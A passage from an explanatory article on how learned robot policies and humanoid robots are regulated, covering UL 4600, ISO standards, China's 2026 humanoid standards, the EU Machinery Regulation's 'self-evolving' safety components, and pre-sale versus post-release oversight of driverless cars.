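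### A safety case instead of a list

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers autonomous products that work without human supervision, chiefly driverless cars. Koopman was its principal author. The maker must present a safety case for the whole product, including its learned components, the data used to train them and how updates will work. The standard does not set a required mileage or success rate. An independent assessor judges whether the argument is complete and whether the evidence supports it.

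Under ISO 10218, the main question about the network that detects people is whether the protective stop reaches level d. UL 4600 would also require the maker to explain why it believes the network detects crouching workers, how it chose the test images and how it would learn of a mistake after release. The University of York has published similar guidance for autonomous systems in general, including a template for arguing that a robot stays safe outside its intended conditions.

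This approach suits learned policies better because it doesn't depend on parts with known failure rates. But like conservative Bayesian inference, it can't supply missing evidence. Assessors may also disagree about the same argument, and a buyer can't easily compare two safety cases. An ISO 10218 certificate is easier to check, but it can be valid without covering the robot's most serious danger.

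### Robots that must balance

None of three existing standards fully covers a humanoid robot in a factory. BSI, the British standards body, explains that ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of a robot that moves around, and that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that balance actively. ISO 13482 doesn't cover industrial sites.

The planned ISO 25785-1 should fill this gap. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, told ZDNet Korea that the industry found it hard to agree on what a humanoid is. The standard therefore covers any industrial mobile robot that needs active control to stay upright, however many legs or wheels it has. Work began in May 2025 and involves more than 120 experts from 17 countries. They aim to publish the standard around May 2028, which Franklin calls fast for a standard.

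By mid-2026 the text was a committee draft. It covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, and it leaves out robots whose movement an operator controls entirely, as well as loads such as molten metal or acid. ISO plans to develop a second part separately to cover installation, so a factory owner may have to wait beyond 2028 for rules on fitting a humanoid into a production line. For homes, the draft refers makers to standards such as ISO 13482. ISO also has a working draft of safety requirements common to industrial and service robots.

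### China's 90%

China has moved faster. Its market regulator approved six national standards for humanoid robots in 2026, and they take effect on 1 April 2027, according to Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026). Five set technical requirements, and the sixth describes a simulated platform that tests different companies' robots in the same scenes under the same rules. Gasgoo gives the number of only one standard, and its prefix, GB/T, marks it as voluntary.

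Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) reports several of the figures:

| What the standards cover | Figure |
|---|---|
| Grasping rigid objects with one arm | at least 90% success |
| Grasping soft or fragile objects | at least 85% success |
| Top walking speed on flat ground, without a load | at least 1 m/s |
| Moving a heavy object to a set place | 15 kg or more, as a recommendation |
| Updating the robot's reading of its own joints and posture | at least 200 times a second |
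| Walking speed near people | at most 0.5 m/s, as a recommendation |

All but the last describe capability rather than safety. A robot that attempts 100 grasps an hour with a 90% success rate fails ten times an hour, but the success rate doesn't show whether those failures, or the arm's movements between grasps, endanger anyone.

Performance Level d also requires far more evidence than a grasping test provides. If a robot makes 29 successful grasps in a row, its maker can be 95% confident that it succeeds at least 90% of the time under the test conditions. The maker could finish that test in an afternoon, but would need three million failure-free hours to show Performance Level d by running the robot. If the test were instead 20 grasps with a pass mark of 18, a robot with a true success rate of only 85% would pass about 40% of the time.

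The speed limit near people does concern safety, because a slower robot needs less room to stop, but it helps only if the robot detects the person. The limit also applies only to walking, so it doesn't address an arm, which can swing much faster than the robot walks, or a humanoid that can fall on someone while standing still.

E Lei, who heads standards at the Beijing centre that led the drafting of the motion-control part, told Beijing Daily that the figures are minimums, not upper limits. They are useful as a minimum test of competence because a buyer can reject a robot that fails them, but it would be a mistake to treat a pass as permission to work among people.

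*ARC*, a proposal from the company Wybe Labs (Eide and Holt, 2026), gives the example of a care-home resident who asks a robot for insulin. The robot may be able to fetch and hand over the medicine, but it should refuse and call a nurse. *ARC* proposes giving permission to one identified robot for one kind of task at one site, and not counting evidence from a hospital towards permission for a private home. Under this proposal, a robot that learns on site could not receive as much autonomy as one with a frozen policy.

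Eide and Holt's sample threshold for a robot to work in an institution is at least 400 supervised hours with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, or one in 400 hours. Even if nobody were injured in those 400 hours, the record would support only the claim that injuries happen at most once every 133 hours on average. Eide and Holt acknowledge that their figures are proposals and have not been empirically validated.

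China's standards may come to cover more of this. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a draft plan to write these standards by 2028. They would cover testing, safety governance and ethics.

### What counts as "self-evolving"?

European law applies to far more robots than any one of these standards does. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will replace an older directive on 20 January 2027. It covers machines for both consumers and professional users, including home robots, but it does not cover cars.

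For most machines, the maker assesses the product and declares that it complies. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories that need an independent assessment. Four are mechanical, such as lifts for servicing vehicles. The other two concern safety components, whether sold separately or built into a machine, with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". The Machinery Expert Group (2026), which advises the European Commission, confirms that these categories require a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a national government.

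The wording makes two conditions. The component must have self-evolving behaviour, and it must ensure a safety function. This is how the rule would apply to different parts of a robot:

| Part of the robot | Does it need an independent assessment? |
|---|---|
| Learned policy that packs boxes, with a separate system to protect people | No, because the policy performs no safety function |
| Conventional safety scanner that detects people | Not if the maker fully applies suitable harmonised standards |
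| Neural network that detects people and keeps learning after sale | Yes |
| The same network with its parameters frozen | Disputed |

The law therefore treats a learned policy much as ISO 10218 does. A small network that stops the robot may need independent assessment, while a vision-language-action model with billions of parameters may not need it. A humanoid's learned balance software is harder to classify because that depends on whether staying upright counts as a safety function.

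The testing company Intertek argues that "self-evolving" covers any system that can respond flexibly to new inputs, even if it stopped learning before sale. Under this broad reading, a frozen network that detects people would need assessment by a notified body. Intertek has a commercial interest in this reading because it sells services to companies that have to comply.

The ordinary meaning of "evolving" supports a narrower reading. So does another passage of the Regulation, quoted by IBF Solutions, which requires makers to assess hazards foreseeable "as an intended evolution of its fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic". That wording fits a machine that changes during its life better than one that stays as it was when sold. Nguyen and colleagues also use the term narrowly. They call an update self-evolution only if it comes from the robot's own experience, lasts, and involves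 some initiative by the robot, and a frozen policy meets none of these conditions.

The narrow reading probably fits the text better, but it would leave the two categories nearly empty, because the vast majority of AI systems have fixed parameters once in use, as Intertek (2025) notes. The broad reading addresses the danger better because it also covers frozen networks, which are no easier to verify than networks that keep learning, except that they don't change during testing.

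The difference may be smaller in practice. A second list in the Regulation includes devices that detect people, and their makers can avoid assessment by a notified body only by fully applying harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. The Commission lists these standards as ways to comply, but EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) reports that none listed under the Regulation yet addresses AI. A frozen network sold as a device to detect people might therefore need an independent assessment on either reading.

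Official guidance may settle the question. In May 2026, *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026), from the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery, listed a sheet on the two categories. The Commission's full guide to the Regulation was due by the end of 2026. The guide's first chapters, approved on 5 November, explain the safety requirements but could still change, according to IBF Solutions.

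Neither reading fits well with a frozen policy that the maker replaces every six weeks. Each version stays fixed, yet the robot may change more in a year than one that learns slowly on site. The Regulation requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is roughly a physical or digital change that the maker did not plan and that creates enough extra danger to need new protective measures. A planned update may not count, even if it turns out to be harmful.

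### AI rules move into machinery law

Without Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, a robot with an AI safety component would also have come under the EU's AI Act, and its maker might have had to satisfy two sets of technical rules. The regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, moves the AI requirements for machinery into the Machinery Regulation. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by KAN, the German commission that represents worker safety in standards work, describes the change as a late proposal that remained contentious for a long time.

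The Commission must now write the AI requirements for machines, which must apply by 2 August 2028. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* says these requirements have to reflect the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Those rules include risk management, training data quality, human oversight, accuracy, automatic logs, monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents. The monitoring and incident reports could produce the accident record that humanoids and warehouse robots lack.

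The Machinery Regulation will therefore apply without its detailed AI requirements for about 18 months, from January 2027 to August 2028. Its general safety requirements will still apply, and self-evolving safety components will still need independent assessment. In the meantime, makers can rely on harmonised standards written for the AI Act. EUROGIP warns that the level of protection will depend on what the Commission writes and how well it adapts the requirements to machines.

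A similar overlap affects ordinary robots. The Commission listed the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 as a harmonised standard on 7 September 2026, but under the old directive, which applies for only a few more months. According to the Machinery Expert Group, the first list of harmonised standards under the new Regulation was a priority in April.

### Before sale or after release

European authorities approve a type of car before its maker may sell it. In the United States, the manufacturer instead certifies its own compliance with federal standards for brakes, lights, crash protection and the like, none of which tests whether software can drive. States decide whether driverless cars may use their roads. California, for example, issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. Once the cars are in service, companies report crashes to NHTSA and recall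 vehicles with safety defects.

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent assessment before sale | Known hazards and weak safety functions, before anyone is exposed | Situations nobody listed, and faults in later updates |
| Self-certification | Breaches of explicit technical rules | Anything without a rule, including poor driving |
| State permits | Applicants with weak evidence, and companies whose cars behave dangerously | Problems that the company does not disclose and nobody else sees |
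| Crash reports | Patterns across a whole fleet | Near misses, and rates per mile if the company withholds its mileage |
| Recalls | Faults shared by every car | A fix that doesn't work |

Waymo's trouble with school buses shows the limits of approval before sale. A software release in August 2025 created the fault, so an assessor who had approved the cars a year earlier could not have found it. If an authority required approval of every release and each approval took three months, the whole fleet would always run software at least three months old, still containing any dangerous faults that engineers had already fixed in the next version.

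Oversight after release found the fault within weeks, but only because the cars had already driven past buses with children nearby. This oversight also depends on outsiders seeing mistakes and on a regulator with the power to act. California could keep Waymo off its freeways because the company needs the state's permission to operate. A permit is more useful than a certificate from a single assessment because the state can restrict it when new evidence emerges.

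The American approach would work less well for other robots. No federal agency approves a warehouse humanoid's behaviour before sale, and near misses can't trigger a recall if employers don't have to report them. European law has stronger requirements before sale, although for most robots the maker does the assessment.

### 324 models against 149 criteria

Rules are only one of the things keeping learned policies out of factories. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, by Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026) of Siemens and the University of Wuppertal, examines 324 robotic foundation models that can handle objects. These are broadly trained models that can adapt to many tasks or robots, and they include vision-language-action models. The paper draws up 149 criteria from what industry needs, including safety, speed of computation, reliable perception and affordable installation.

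Checking every model against every criterion took 48,276 decisions. A language model, instructed to be conservative, helped make them. The researchers validated its judgements against experts' judgements. Even the highest-rated models met only a fraction of the criteria. They tended to do well in one or two areas and poorly in the rest, so a model with strong perception might still be too slow or lack safety features.

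A model with a low score isn't necessarily dangerous, because some criteria concern cost or convenience, and a separate safety system can provide protection that the model lacks. Conservative scoring may also miss abilities that developers didn't describe in their papers. Ultra's packing robots are useful in warehouses with a person on call, which suggests that a model can be worth using long before it meets every criterion. But the survey supports Kube and colleagues' conclusion that better benchmark scores alone won't make these models ready for industry.

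They also rank robot control in five levels, from fixed programs to generalists that learn new tasks from instructions or a live demonstration. Today's foundation models are at the fourth level and usually need further training for each job. Robots at the fifth level would have to adapt while they work. If that adaptation affected a safety function, then under any interpretation of "self-evolving" the robot would fall under the Machinery Regulation's strictest procedure.

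### Too early or too late

People who oppose early rules worry that a standard will lock in the designs of its time. ISO 10218 is a good example. The 2011 edition required safety functions to be nearly equally reliable on every industrial robot, however small. Lighter and weaker arms came onto the market, but their makers had to wait until 2025 for requirements that accounted for their size. Fourteen years is a long time for learned robots. Franklin says ISO reviews its standards at least every five years, but Physical Intelligence needed only about three months to complete many of the chores Holson had thought too hard.

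Some of the numbers in China's standards could have the same effect. E Lei says that a humanoid that updates its joint readings fewer than 200 times a second can barely move. If so, the rule excludes nothing useful today, but someone might later design a robot that balances well with slower updates. He answers the general worry by saying that the standards leave companies free to choose their own technical route, and that early guidance keeps them from building incompatible parts.

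The case against waiting to set standards is mostly commercial. Franklin points out that standards aren't laws, but companies have to follow them once customers or regulators demand certification. Without a standard, a factory manager has to decide alone whether a humanoid may work beside the staff, and an insurer has no certificate to ask for and no accident record to base a price on. Buyers also can't compare products. Beijing Daily reports that makers of sorting robots count parcels per hour in different ways. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that safety standards lag behind the technology.

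Missing rules have not stopped every deployment, though. Waymo expanded without a federal driving test for its software, and Eide and Holt cite a company that reports more than 1.25 million autonomous deliveries in hospitals. The lack of rules probably matters most for humanoids that work beside people, where an employer is liable for injuries and no standard yet covers the risk of the robot falling.

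How much a rule restricts design depends on what it regulates. A maker can redesign a robot's whole policy and still meet a limit on contact force, but a minimum sensor rate restricts how it builds the robot. Regulators could now require companies to report injuries, operating hours and software versions, which would barely restrict design and would give insurers the record they lack. A numerical limit on rare injuries caused by a learned policy would be premature, because no maker could yet show before release that its robot met it.
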